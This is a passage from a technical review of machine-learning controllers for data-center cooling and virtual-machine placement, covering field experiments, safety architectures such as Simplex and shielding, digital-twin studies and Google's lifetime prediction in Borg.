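| 20.5°C or cooler | Up to 70% of maximum | 95.3 | 106.4 | +12% |
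| Above 20.5°C | Up to 70% | 107.9 | 104.9 | −3% |
| 20.5°C or cooler | Above 70% | 170.3 | 130.5 | −23% |
| Above 20.5°C | Above 70% | 187.8 | 128.7 | −31% |
| All conditions | All loads | 142.2 | 116.7 | −18% |

The PID controllers were cheaper when the water was cool and the servers were lightly loaded. The learned controller gained its advantage under heavy load, where coordination between units matters more. The mix of conditions differed a little between the two periods, but the learned controller's overall advantage is still about 17 percent when its results are weighted by the mix from the PID period.

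These percentages overstate the money saved because the score, unlike a real bill, squares each setting. In dollars, cooling with the learned controller cost 94 percent as much as with the PID controllers when both had the same targets. A version that directly controlled the cold-aisle temperature cost 90.7 percent as much. The 6 percent saving better measures the effect of coordination, because part of the larger saving came from letting temperature and pressure run slightly higher.

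The PID controllers had cooler water on average during their week, which should have helped them, but a one-day test is too short to include a heat wave, a failed fan or a change of season. Discarding a quarter of the readings also removes the times when a controller had difficulty reaching its targets. Lazic and colleagues described about 9 percent as a potential saving and wrote that a precise figure would need longer experiments.

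Jadhav and Liu (2026) cite this experiment inaccurately in *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*. They credit it with a "rigorously documented 17.9% cost reduction" at Google's data centers, but that figure matches the fall in the controller's score on one floor, from 142.2 to 116.7, not a fall in dollar cost. They also write that Lazic and colleagues criticized Google's 40 percent result for its lack of peer review and reproducibility, but the 2018 paper contains no such criticism. It mentions DeepMind's work once, as a demonstration that machine learning can improve PUE, and describes its own work as complementary. One of the paper's reviewers had complained that it did not compare the two systems.

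### BCOOLER in two commercial facilities

Luo and colleagues tested a controller called BCOOLER on two chiller plants outside the data center industry. One cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other cooled a commercial building with a shopping center, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The experiment is relevant to data centers because the core algorithm is similar to the one that controls cooling at Google, and Luo and colleagues describe it in far more detail than Google has. The buildings were in some ways harder to control than a data center because their demand for cooling was less steady.

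Every five minutes, BCOOLER read 50 measurements and chose values for 12 actions. At one facility, these included the water temperature for each of three chillers (40 to 52°F, or 4 to 11°C), the temperature of the water from the cooling towers, the flow of condenser water, and the number of chillers, towers and pumps running. BCOOLER therefore controlled much more than a system that sets one airflow target, though its commands still passed through the local control system.

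Ten neural networks predicted the effects of each possible combination. They had the same structure but started from different random weights and received the training data in a different order, so their predictions differed most where the data did little to constrain them. Each network predicted the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes and, for each of 24 limits on the plant's behavior, the most extreme value that the limited measurement would reach in that time. The software used the mean of the ten predictions, μ, as its estimate and their standard deviation, σ, as its uncertainty.

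BCOOLER then chose a combination in three steps:

1. It generated up to 100,000 candidates that satisfied all 59 action constraints. Most were close to the current settings, and a few were further away.
2. It kept a candidate only if μ + ασ ≤ u for every observation constraint, where u is the limit and α sets the degree of caution. Luo and colleagues set α to 1.
3. From the remaining candidates, it usually chose the one with the lowest μ + ασ for power.

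An invented example shows how the uncertainty affects the choice. Suppose the supply water must not exceed 7.0°C and only three candidates are available.

| Candidate | Predicted peak water temperature | Temperature plus uncertainty | Predicted power | Power plus uncertainty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.8 ± 0.4°C | 7.2°C | 400 ± 10 kW | 410 kW | Rejected |
| B | 6.5 ± 0.2°C | 6.7°C | 410 ± 30 kW | 440 kW | Allowed |
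| C | 6.6 ± 0.3°C | 6.9°C | 420 ± 5 kW | 425 kW | Chosen |

Candidate A has the lowest predicted power and a predicted temperature below the limit, but the networks' temperature predictions differ too much. B's predicted power is lower than C's, but so uncertain that C scores better.

BCOOLER experimented in 5 percent of its decisions, about 14 a day. It subtracted the uncertainty from the predicted power instead of adding it, which gives B a score of 380 and C a score of 415. It then picked at random with a strong preference for low scores, so B would be the likely choice, and its result would give the networks new information to learn from. A would still be excluded, because the temperature filter applies to experiments too.

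An α of 1 gives a modest margin. If prediction errors followed a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a candidate that only just passed the filter would break its limit about one time in six. Disagreement among the networks also measures error imperfectly, because all ten are trained on the same records and can make the same mistake.

### Making the constraints workable

BCOOLER was guaranteed to meet only the 59 action constraints. Luo and colleagues designed it to meet the 24 observation constraints if its predictions were correct, and they made manual adjustments when that was not enough.

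The constraints were hard to write down. A facility manager could tell at once whether a situation was acceptable, but had never had to list every unacceptable situation in advance. Some of the rules conflicted, and at times no candidate passed the filters. The team also compared BCOOLER's decisions with those of the conventional controller and found that the conventional controller sometimes took actions that BCOOLER was not allowed to take. They worked with Trane to relax those constraints, so the operating envelope was partly set during the experiment.

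The team wrote rules to choose the number of chillers and left the other settings to the learned model. A chiller was not supposed to switch on or off more than once every two hours, so choosing the number well required a forecast two hours ahead, but the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The team also removed the order in which chillers start from BCOOLER's control, because that order could change only every few weeks.

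The historical records were poor training data here as well. The conventional controller had chosen settings so consistently that the networks learned to predict power use from the weather and the load without using the actions. Their average error was low, but they were useless for choosing between settings. Luo and colleagues found the problem by changing one action at a time and comparing the predicted effect with the one they expected from engineers' knowledge and historical data. For example, two chillers should use more power than one at low load. They built a few dozen such tests, which became the main criterion for releasing a new model. They eventually trained only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, although they had about ten times as much from the conventional controller.

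Faulty sensors caused a subtler problem by affecting what BCOOLER learned. In one case, a chiller's own thermometer read 2°F (1.1°C) higher than the thermometer on the main supply pipe, where a 45°F (7.2°C) limit applied. BCOOLER learned that it could set the chiller to 47°F and the water would still read 45°F at the main pipe. Luo and colleagues count this among its improvements, which is correct if the main thermometer was accurate. If that thermometer had read too low, BCOOLER would have supplied water that was too warm while the readings stayed within the limit.

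### Three months of alternating days

At each facility, BCOOLER and Trane's conventional controller ran the plant on alternate days for three months, so both operated in similar weather and on a similar mix of weekdays and weekends. Luo and colleagues discarded the two hours after each handover, when the plant was still responding to the previous controller. They compared the two controllers only during hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load, then averaged the differences, weighting each by how often that combination of temperature and load occurred.

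BCOOLER cut the chiller plant's energy use by 9 percent at one facility and 13 percent at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) attributes the 9 percent saving to the university and the 13 percent saving to the mixed-use building, based on the order in which Luo and colleagues introduce the two facilities.

The comparison of BCOOLER with the conventional controller is the strongest test of energy savings in the three experiments. Trane had already tuned that controller while preparing the plants, so BCOOLER's savings came on top of those improvements. Part of the savings came from changing the balance between cooling towers and chillers. The conventional controller kept the condenser water at a fixed temperature, whereas BCOOLER often made it colder.

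The savings may not hold for a whole year. The tests ran between the warm and cool seasons, and BCOOLER saved the most when it was cool outside and the load was low. On hot days with a heavy load, it still beat the conventional controller, but by less, probably because equipment running near full capacity leaves a controller few choices. The cumulative saving grew during the test, which Luo and colleagues suggest could reflect more data, software fixes or the arrival of autumn. They had too little time to test these explanations separately.

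BCOOLER's safety record was similar to the conventional controller's. Both met the observation constraints most of the time but violated some of them. Some of those limits had been set too tight, and the team corrected them. Luo and colleagues conclude that BCOOLER kept occupants as comfortable as before. A server hall tolerates occasional violations less easily than a shopping center does, so a data center operator would want to know how far and for how long each limit was exceeded.

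The conventional controller ran each plant by default, and BCOOLER could take over only after an operator flipped a switch. The conventional controller resumed automatically if BCOOLER broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance or failed to produce an action. Staff on either side could also end AI control whenever its choices made them uncomfortable. After a manual shutdown, someone at Trane had to flip the switch again before BCOOLER could resume.

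### Two server rooms in China

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports 2024 tests of a controller in two rooms of a large commercial data center. The team came mainly from Tsinghua University and the company Global Data Solutions. The rooms hosted servers for a large Chinese video site. Room A had 11 air-cooling units and about 550 kilowatts of servers, and Room B had 10 units and about 610 kilowatts.

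The controller was trained entirely on old records, about 180,000 from Room A and 140,000 from Room B, taken every five minutes over 15 to 20 months. Training on old records had worked poorly for Lazic and colleagues and for BCOOLER, and these records had the same weakness, because the PID controllers had kept to a narrow range of settings. Zhan and colleagues tried to compensate by building knowledge of the room into the model. They represented sensors and cooling units as points in a network and connected those close enough to affect each other. They also trained one model to predict the next change in the room and another to work backward from the result, and penalized any disagreement between the two. They derive this penalty from the symmetry of physical laws under time reversal, but heat does not flow backward in a real room, so the penalty is easier to defend as a consistency check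 on the model.

The policy then learned to choose settings with a high expected reward while staying close to the recorded ones. The reward fell with the cube of each fan's speed and with each valve's opening. It also fell as temperatures rose, through a term for every cold-aisle sensor:

penalty = ln(1 + e^(T − limit))

With a limit of 25°C, the penalty before weighting is 0.05 at 22°C, 0.69 at 25°C and 3.05 at 28°C. The penalty rises smoothly through the limit, so the policy can reduce it by keeping temperatures further below 25°C. But the policy can still exceed the limit if other terms in the reward outweigh the penalty.

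### From four units to the whole room

At first the operator let the software control only four units in each room, while the PID controllers ran the others. The four were in facing pairs, so they mainly affected one hot aisle and two cold aisles. After the team showed that this worked, the operator let the software control six units and finally all of them. Zhan and colleagues do not state what result the operator required before each increase.

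They measured efficiency as the energy used by all the air units in a room divided by the energy used by its servers. A lower percentage is better.

| Units under learned control | Dates in 2024 | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | May 5–6 | 4.3–4.4% | 6.0% |
| 4 | May 7–9 | 3.6–3.7% | 5.2% |
| 6 | September 23–29 | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| All | November 11–12 (A), October 30–November 1 (B) | 3.4% | 4.9% |

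The reported savings of 14 to 21 percent are reductions in this ratio. Most of the benefit came from the first four units. In Room A they were only about a third of the equipment, yet the total power of the air units fell from about 24 to 20 kilowatts. This is plausible under the cube law, because four typical units could save that much by running their fans about 20 percent slower.

The main weakness is that Zhan and colleagues compared the autumn results with two days of PID control in May, although they selected periods with similar server loads. The figures for full control, 20 and 21 percent, therefore include the effects of anything else that changed in half a year. The results from May 7 to 9, which range from 14 to 18 percent, are more convincing because they came right after the PID days.

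Two further tests support the conclusion that the saving is real. In Room B, the learned controller ran four units for 14 days from June 17, and the PID controllers ran them for the next 14 days. The learned controller used less energy at every level of server load. When the learned controller took over all the units in each room that autumn, the ratio dropped noticeably from one day to the next. Alternating the controllers, as Luo and colleagues did, would have given a more reliable estimate of the saving.

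The policy mostly slowed the fans and opened the water valves slightly further. That could shift some energy use to the pumps and chillers, which the ratio leaves out. Zhan and colleagues checked for this and found no noticeable change in the speed of the chilled-water pumps or the temperature of the incoming water, but they did not report the chillers' energy use. If the plant also served other rooms, a small extra demand from one room would be hard to see in those readings.

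### Direct commands without a described check

Every five minutes, the software wrote fan speeds and valve openings directly to the air units over Modbus, a common protocol for industrial equipment. Zhan and colleagues describe no independent check on these commands, in their own software or in the building's controls, and no automatic return to PID control. Before deployment, they evaluated candidate policies on recorded data and inspected the policies' outputs without connecting them to the equipment. The units or the operator may have had protections that the paper doesn't mention, but the system as described had more direct control over its equipment than BCOOLER and fewer safeguards.

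To avoid abrupt changes in its commands, the software averaged each new output with the previous four, but this could slow its response in an emergency. If the policy suddenly called for full cooling, the units would receive only a fifth of the change at first and all of it 20 minutes later. Lazic and colleagues' controller also limited the size of each change, but it could make another change after 30 seconds.

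Zhan and colleagues report more than 2,000 hours (about 83 days) of operation without a breach of the temperature limit. If breaches occurred at random at a rate of 13 a year, there would still be a 5 percent chance of seeing none in that time. The cold aisles stayed well below the 25°C limit, which suggests there was a margin and not just good luck. But the record provides little evidence about rare events such as a failed chiller, and Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that penalties in the reward may not ensure safety in special conditions.

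Zhan and colleagues could not try rival methods in the production rooms, so they built a small testbed with 22 servers and one air conditioner and lowered the temperature limit to 22°C. Each method ran for six hours at each of three server loads. Two learned methods, CCA and CQL, saved energy but exceeded the limit. The researchers' own method never exceeded it and, by their account, was the most efficient at every load.

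CQL failed to keep the servers cool enough even though it is designed to be cautious. It deliberately gives low estimates to actions missing from the records so that it doesn't overrate untested settings, but this caution concerns the data rather than server temperatures. The comparison was less fair to CCA, which normally learns by trial and error in a simulator but here had to learn from records alone.

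The testbed differed from the production rooms in other ways. Its air conditioner had its own compressor, and cooling used more than a quarter as much energy as the servers, compared with about 5 percent for the data center's air units. The software sent the air conditioner a temperature setpoint instead of driving its fan directly. The tests show that some learned methods can break a limit within hours, but they are weak evidence of how the methods would rank in a full-size room.

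### What the percentages measure

Savings from different experiments are hard to compare because each team chooses which equipment to count. Ullah and colleagues cite a review in which reported energy reductions range from 2 to 89 percent for machine learning and from about 5 to 90 percent for rules of thumb. These ranges are too wide to show which kind of method is better.

A boundary can also create savings that do not exist. If a controller lets one heated room get colder, warmth flows in from the room next door, whose heater then has to work harder. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, proved that counting only the controlled room overstates the saving in such cases. When prices change slowly, the size of the error relative to the true saving is

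error ÷ true saving = (heat conductance to the next room) ÷ (heat conductance to the outdoors)

Controlling only part of a building can bias savings estimates because heat flows between that part and the spaces next to it. For a room with no outside walls, none of the apparent saving is real. Of 80 published field studies in commercial buildings, 46 controlled only part of a building, and none of the 46 explicitly accounted for this heat flow. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Adjacent Heat Transfer Effects Can Bias Savings Estimates When Controlling Only Part*, simulated a two-story house over a winter and found that the controlled floor appeared to save $103 while the house as a whole saved $62, an overstatement of 65 percent.

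A similar error can occur in server rooms, because when one air unit slows down, the others may have to work harder. Zhan and colleagues avoided it within each room by counting every air unit, including those still under PID control. However, none of the three experiments covered the whole plant. Lazic and colleagues counted the air handlers' power and water use but did not measure the chillers. Luo and colleagues counted the chiller plant but not the fans inside the buildings, which may have to move more air if the water arrives warmer.

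The table lists these results together with the operators' own figures.

| Experiment or operator | Reported saving | Percentage of what | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2016 | 40% | Energy used for cooling at one site | The same plant without recommendations |
| Google, 2018 | About 30% | Power used per ton of cooling | The site's historical baseline |
| Meta | 20% | Supply-fan energy in one region | The previous airflow control |
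| Lazic and colleagues | 6% and 9.3% | Dollar cost of running the air handlers on one floor | A week of PID control |
| Luo and colleagues | 9% and 13% | Chiller-plant energy at two commercial facilities | Tuned conventional rules on alternating days |
| Zhan and colleagues | 14–21% | Air-unit energy relative to server energy in two rooms | PID control on other dates |

None of these figures is a percentage of a data center's total electricity. Converting one means multiplying it by the share of the total that the counted equipment uses. For example, if a site draws 110 megawatts (100 for servers, 6 for cooling, and 4 for electrical losses and other loads), a controller that cuts cooling power by 30 percent saves 1.8 megawatts, or about 1.6 percent of the site's energy. Zhan and colleagues measured their savings of 14 to 21 percent on air units that use only 4 to 6 percent as much energy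 as the servers, so those savings equal 0.6 to 1.2 percent of the servers' energy.

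## What theory and simulation can show about safe cooling control

Before a controller runs a plant, engineers can address some failures that are too rare to show up in field tests. They can prove that a failure cannot happen if certain assumptions hold, and they can simulate breakdowns that nobody would deliberately cause in a real plant. Both approaches rely on a model of the plant, so any error in the model carries over to the conclusions.

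### A simple controller in reserve

Lui Sha of the University of Illinois developed the Simplex architecture for systems that need software too complex to verify. His paper *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* explains the principle with two sorting programs, a slow one that engineers can prove correct and a faster one that they can't. They run the fast program, check that its output is in order, and use the slow program whenever the answer is wrong or late. The combination always sorts correctly, whatever faults the fast program has.

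Because there is no single correct cooling command to check against, Simplex checks whether a command would leave the plant in a state that a simpler controller could keep safe. If it might not, the simpler controller takes over. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose complex flight-control software has a backup based on the older, simpler control laws of the 747. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range that the backup can handle.

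In a data center, conventional rules could serve as the backup for a learned controller, with a decision module switching between them. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the backup can keep the plant within its limits from that state onward. The recoverable range is narrower than the permitted range because equipment takes time to respond. The decision module also needs a margin for whatever might happen before its next check.

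In a hypothetical server hall with a limit of 27°C, the air can warm by up to 0.5°C a minute. The backup needs four minutes to restore full cooling, so it can recover only from temperatures up to 25°C. If the decision module checks every five minutes, the air could warm by 2.5°C between checks, so the module has to switch to the backup at 22.5°C. Checking every 30 seconds would raise the switching point to 24.75°C. If a denser hall warmed by 1°C a minute, a module that checked every five minutes would have to switch at 18°C, which would leave the learned controller almost no room to save energy.

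Simplex switches before the plant breaks a limit, unlike Google's failover and BCOOLER's automatic return to conventional control as their developers describe them.

### When the guarantee holds

The proof requires a correct model of the plant, including how fast it can heat up and what the backup can do to cool it. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how a system behaves, so that the original design no longer works. For example, if a chiller fails in the invented hall, the backup may be unable to restore full cooling in four minutes, or at all.

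The sensors must also work. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes a Simplex design for drones in which both controllers receive the same sensor data. A false reading can then mislead both. If the thermometer in the invented hall reads 2°C too low, the decision module will accept a true temperature of 24.5°C. The air could reach 27°C by the next check and 29°C before the backup restores full cooling.

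Recovery also depends on the backup and the decision module running on time in every control cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If an operating-system fault crashes the decision module, the guarantee no longer applies. This is a reason to run the decision module and the backup on separate equipment at the site, so that they keep working if the learned controller crashes or the connection to the cloud is lost.

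Proving that the backup is safe can be difficult too. *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* (Yang, Islam and colleagues) uses a mathematical boundary to identify the states from which a backup can recover. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace an advance proof of the backup's safety. That could help data centers, where operators usually trust conventional rules because of years of use rather than proof.

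### Correcting or rejecting a command

Shielding leaves the learned controller in charge but replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018) adds a safety layer that finds the smallest change that would satisfy the limits. If a is the original command, the layer chooses

safe command = the a′ that minimizes ‖a′ − a‖, among all commands predicted to be safe

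A small liquid-cooling example shows the calculation. Jadhav and Liu use this energy balance for the coolant leaving the servers:

return temperature = supply temperature + heat ÷ (flow × heat capacity)

Suppose servers release 1,000 kilowatts into coolant that arrives at 25°C and must not leave above 42°C. The coolant absorbs 3.5 kilojoules per kilogram for each degree it warms. To save pump power, a learned controller sets the flow to 14 kilograms per second. At that flow, the coolant is predicted to leave at 45.4°C, so the shield raises the flow to 16.8 kilograms per second, the lowest flow that keeps the coolant within the 42°C limit. The shield would leave a command of 20 kilograms per second unchanged.

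The corrected command leaves no margin for error. If the servers' heat output rises by 10 percent before the next command, the coolant will leave at 43.7°C. A shield may also have no safe command available. Jadhav and Liu simulated a year of cooling at Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with limits on how fast the settings could change and an override that raised the flow when necessary. At nine of about 47,000 points, the coolant still exceeded 42°C, by up to 0.9°C, because the pumps were already at full capacity, but it stayed below the equipment's limit of 45°C.

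A shield must also predict the effects of commands correctly. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* proposes pretraining the safety model on old records so that it can protect the system from the start. Such records were poor training data in two of the field experiments. *District Cooling System Control for Providing Operating Reserve* (2021) uses an energy balance instead. If its safety layer calculates that a command would push the chillers' power above a cap, it makes the smallest change to the command that keeps power within the cap.

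A shield that checks only one step ahead may approve a series of commands that gradually use up the safety margin. Lyapunov methods can prevent this. A Lyapunov function assigns every state of the plant a number that is zero at the target and grows with distance from it. If every permitted command lowers that number, the plant cannot drift away from the target.

In the coolant example, suppose the target is 38°C and the function is (T − 38)², which equals 4 at 40°C. Reducing the flow to 17.9 kilograms per second would bring the coolant to 41°C. That is below the limit, but the function would rise to 9, so the method rejects the command. A flow of 20.4 kilograms per second would bring the coolant to 39°C and lower the function to 1, so the method allows that command.

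For a real plant, someone has to find a suitable function and make sure that an acceptable command always exists. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018) constructs such functions with linear programming, a standard optimization technique. Its constraints apply to the expected total of a quantity such as degree-minutes above a limit, so a controller could satisfy them and still overheat the servers badly on a rare occasion. *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior* (2023) aims for a stricter guarantee that limits how much worse a learned policy can do than trusted conventional rules at every moment of every run. This guarantee protects a data center only as well as those rules do.

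Researchers have adapted these ideas to cooling. Ullah and colleagues describe a 2023 Lyapunov method by Cao and colleagues that checks temperatures rack by rack instead of assuming that the whole hall is equally warm. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) says explicit constraints are increasingly used because black-box controllers are difficult to deploy in critical infrastructure.

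### Learned control in simulated plants

Three recent projects used digital twins, which are simulations built to match particular equipment. Naug and colleagues built LC-Opt from an existing model of Frontier's liquid cooling. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied a way to test commands in a twin before sending them to the plant. *DCoPilot* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used generative AI to produce new controllers when conditions change. None of the reported tests gave the AI control of real cooling equipment.

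| System | What the researchers simulated | Data from real equipment | What the AI controlled in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LC-Opt | Liquid cooling for 5 to 25 server cabinets, with cooling towers | Frontier data for checking the original model | Water and coolant temperatures, coolant flow, valve openings |
| DCVerse | An air-cooled hall and its chiller plant | Historical readings for calibrating the twin | Chilled-water temperature, supply-air temperature, fan speeds |
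| DCoPilot | Server rooms, in some tests with the outdoor plant | Operating data for the component models | Air temperature and airflow, plus plant settings in some tests |

Naug and colleagues compared learned controllers with rules they adapted from ASHRAE's Guideline 36, an industry standard for building controls that was not written specifically for data centers. The rules raise the coolant's temperature by 0.1°C when no cabinet needs more cooling. A cabinet that stays above its critical temperature for two minutes sends three requests, and each request lowers the setpoint by 0.3°C.

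| Controller | Time with servers at 20–40°C | Average cooling-tower power |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline 36 rules | 76.9% | 237 kW |
| Learned coolant temperature and flow | 64.9% | 218 kW |
| The same, plus learned valve openings | 77.1% | 217 kW |
| Best learned controller, including the towers | 95.6% | 207 kW |

Controlling the valves mattered because it let the software send more coolant to busier servers. Without valve control, the learned controller saved power but kept temperatures in range less often than the rule-based controller did. The best learned controller used 13 percent less cooling-tower power than the rule-based one. On a simulated plant with 25 cabinets, which it had not seen in training, it used 20 percent less. With 15 cabinets, it kept temperatures in range more often than the rule-based controller but used 2 percent more power.

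These results depend on the baseline and the training method. A real operator would probably retune rules that let temperatures leave the desired range almost a quarter of the time, so the advantage over a well-run plant may be smaller. The best design, when trained with a different learning algorithm, kept temperatures in range 84 percent of the time and used 225 kilowatts.

Staying within the range 95.6 percent of the time still leaves about an hour a day outside it. Some of that time may be harmlessly cold, since the measure counts temperatures below 20°C as well as those above 40°C. It also treats an excess of one degree the same as an excess of ten.

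Naug and colleagues also trained language models to imitate the learned controller and explain its decisions. The best of these models achieved lower server temperatures and tower power than the controller, but the model's explanations need checking. One published explanation described three temperature readings, which convert to about 42, 41 and 38°C, as tolerable, although two were above the study's own 40°C limit. An expert reviewer accepted that part of the explanation.

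The team also converted the cooling-tower policy into a decision tree, which engineers could examine before installing it. The tree has 1,695 nodes, so it would take far longer to read than an ordinary sequence of operations. The tree's average reward was 370, compared with 397 for the original policy.

### Testing commands in a digital twin

DCVerse connects two loops. The first uses sensor readings from the plant to keep the digital twin up to date, and the second uses the twin to train a collection of policies and test their proposals. For each decision, the software simulates several possible commands, moves any unsafe ones into the safe range, and selects the best. A human expert may then approve the command, change it, or choose a more conservative one. This review is optional, so the same design could be advisory or fully automatic.

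Zhang and colleagues trained and evaluated the policies in a simulated twin of a real data center. A policy that controlled only the air handlers used 3.08 percent less energy than conventional rules, and one that also set the chilled-water temperature used 4.09 percent less. Both kept simulated server-inlet air between 18 and 27°C throughout. The paper's abstract describes case studies on a real cooling system, so readers could think the plant itself saved 4.09 percent. The researchers acknowledge that the method needs broader testing in real data centers.

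The twin predicted total cooling-plant power with an average error of 1.86 percent, nearly half the size of the saving. The error would cancel out if it affected both controllers equally, but it may not have, because the learned policies tended to use slower fans and the better one also tended to use colder water. Zhang and colleagues do not list an error for server-inlet temperature, although the main safety limit applies to it.

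Checking a command in a digital twin can catch a policy's mistakes, but the check is not independent if the policy was trained in the same twin. If the twin underestimates a hot spot, the policy may learn commands that cause it, and those commands may pass the check. Choosing the best of many candidates adds to this risk, since some will score well only because of the twin's errors.

### Generating a controller for new conditions

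A learned controller may need retraining when an operator installs more servers or promises a customer a different temperature range. DCoPilot does most of that training in advance. A language model writes versions of the reward function, and the software tests each one at the extremes of the expected conditions. It then trains controllers in simulation for many combinations of server numbers and temperature limits. A second neural network, called a hypernetwork, learns to turn a description of the conditions into the numerical weights of a suitable controller.

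Li and colleagues simulated 40 days of operation, with a new temperature limit on day 14 and more servers on day 28. DCoPilot supplied a new controller immediately after each change, and the average temperature violation stayed below 0.1°C. A conventional learned controller had to retrain for ten days after a change, and its violations reached 4°C.

Across five kinds of task, DCoPilot's temperatures were outside the permitted range by 0.01 to 0.19°C on average. There could still have been a dangerous event, since an average of 0.19°C over a day could come from a single hour at 4.6°C outside the range. A language model that chose the settings directly did much worse, with averages of 3.1 to 5.9°C. Unlike the models in LC-Opt, it had not been trained on a successful controller's decisions.

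Ordinary PID code written by a language model came much closer to DCoPilot. The PID code's average violations were 0.05 to 0.36°C, though Li and colleagues' text gives the rival methods' range as 0.77 to 8.78°C. DCoPilot's PUE was up to 0.12 lower than the PID code's, but equal in one task. An operator might accept a smaller energy saving to get PID code that engineers can read and test before installing.

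DCoPilot's language model produces the reward function that determines what every later controller is trained to achieve, though it never chooses a temperature itself. The hypernetwork's controllers would go into service immediately, without being tested individually. Li and colleagues acknowledge that training the controllers to avoid violations does not guarantee that they will, and propose adding a safety layer. The method also applies only within the range of conditions covered in training, and only while the layout of the cooling equipment stays the same.

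### From simulator to plant

Zhan and colleagues argue that policies trained in simulators are hard to deploy because simulators differ from real plants, which is one reason they trained theirs on recorded data. Meta, however, trained an airflow policy in a simulator and deployed it.

The two positions are compatible because Meta's policy chose only one airflow setpoint, whereas Zhan and colleagues' policy had to account for how each cooling unit affected nearby racks. A simulator may be accurate enough for Meta's task and still inadequate for Zhan and colleagues' task. Meta's experience shows that deployment is possible for a narrow task, but not that the same approach would work for a controller with more authority.

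Li and colleagues list several sources of mismatch, including airflow, heat transfer, sensor noise and delays in the equipment. According to *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, most studies work at the level of the whole building or treat the data center as one zone with a single temperature. A controller could look safe in such a model while one rack overheats.

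Some practical limits are easier to include in a model, such as how fast pumps and temperatures can change. Jadhav and Liu calculated that better settings could cut Frontier's cooling energy by 30.1 percent if these changes were instant, and by 27.8 percent with realistic limits on their speed. Their method optimizes the settings using a physical model, without a learned controller. They argue that this avoids a gap between simulator and plant because the optimizer uses the same equations as the validated model. This makes the calculation consistent, but a real plant can still depart from the equations, for instance when a heat exchanger clogs.

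Field evidence could settle some of these questions, but little exists. *Reinforcement learning for data center energy efficiency optimization*, by Kahil, Sharma and colleagues, reviewed 65 studies and identified the lack of real-time validation as a major gap. In September 2026, Ullah and colleagues concluded that evidence from deployments had not kept pace with the algorithms. Only three of the 28 control studies they classified reported results from a production facility. One person did the classification. The sample is also small, so Ullah and colleagues estimate that the true share of simulation-only studies could be anywhere from 46 to 82 percent. Companies may also have deployed systems without publishing the results.

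Naug and colleagues propose moving from simulation to a plant in stages. Engineers would first develop safety limits in the simulator, then test the controller on a small physical cooling system. Next, they would run it in shadow mode, where it receives live readings from a data center and computes commands, but the existing system keeps control. Engineers could see whether the commands were sensible, but not how the plant would have responded to them. To learn that, they would let the controller run a small, non-critical part of the plant under supervision before giving it more authority.

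## Learned placement of jobs and virtual machines: production evidence

Google uses machine learning in two ways in its scheduler, Borg. A model predicts how long each virtual machine will keep running, and Borg uses those predictions whenever it places a new one. Separately, an AI system wrote a short scoring rule, which Google tested and installed as ordinary code. Both affect only where work runs, not how much processor time or memory a job may use.

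Schedulers are easier to experiment on than cooling plants because a bad placement usually wastes capacity without damaging equipment. Google has tested predictions of workload lifetimes on live servers.

### Why lifetimes matter

A server becomes empty only when its last virtual machine exits. *LAVA* (Ling, Worah and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons why Google wants empty servers. The largest virtual machines need a server almost to themselves, and security updates go faster on empty servers. Google can also switch empty servers to a low-power mode or move them to another pool. Each extra percentage point of empty servers frees 1 percent of a pool's capacity for these uses.

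About 88 percent of virtual machines run for less than an hour, and together they use only 2 percent of the processor time. Worah and Maas (2025), in *Solving virtual machine puzzles*, report that virtual machines running for more than 30 days are a negligible share of the total but use 18 percent of the resources. One of these can keep a server occupied for weeks after everything else on it has finished.

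### Why a single prediction fails

Microsoft had already developed a method called Lifetime Alignment, which predicts a virtual machine's lifetime once, when it starts, and looks for a server whose other virtual machines should last about as long. A single error can spoil the arrangement. Suppose that 1 in 100 of the virtual machines predicted to be short-lived actually runs for months. If Borg places 70 of them on one server over time, the chance that at least one is long-lived is

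1 − 0.99⁷⁰ ≈ 0.505

The server then stays occupied until that virtual machine exits. Ling and colleagues report that the most efficient version of Microsoft's method quickly lost its advantage as accuracy fell, so Microsoft deployed a version that saves less but tolerates errors better.

A better model can't remove all the errors, because a virtual machine's lifetime may depend on what its owner decides later. The average lifetime of similar machines can also be far from the lifetime of every one of them. Suppose 100 virtual machines look identical when they start, but 95 run for 1 hour and 5 run for 100 hours. Their average lifetime is about 6 hours. But any machine still running after 2 hours must be one of the five, so it has 98 hours left.

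Google's model updates its predictions in the same way. In one of Google's examples, a new virtual machine has an expected lifetime of 0.2 days, or about 5 hours. If it is still running after 1 day, its expected remaining life is 4 days, rising to 10 days if it is still running after 7 days. The expectation grows because each day the machine survives rules out more of the short lifetimes.

The model consists of 2,000 small decision trees. Its inputs include the virtual machine's size, location and priority, and how long it has run so far. Ling and colleagues turned each past virtual machine into several training examples. A virtual machine that lasted 8 days, for instance, would provide one example at 1 day with 7 days left and another at 2 days with 6 left. They trained one model for Google's whole fleet, because separate models for each pool were no more accurate.

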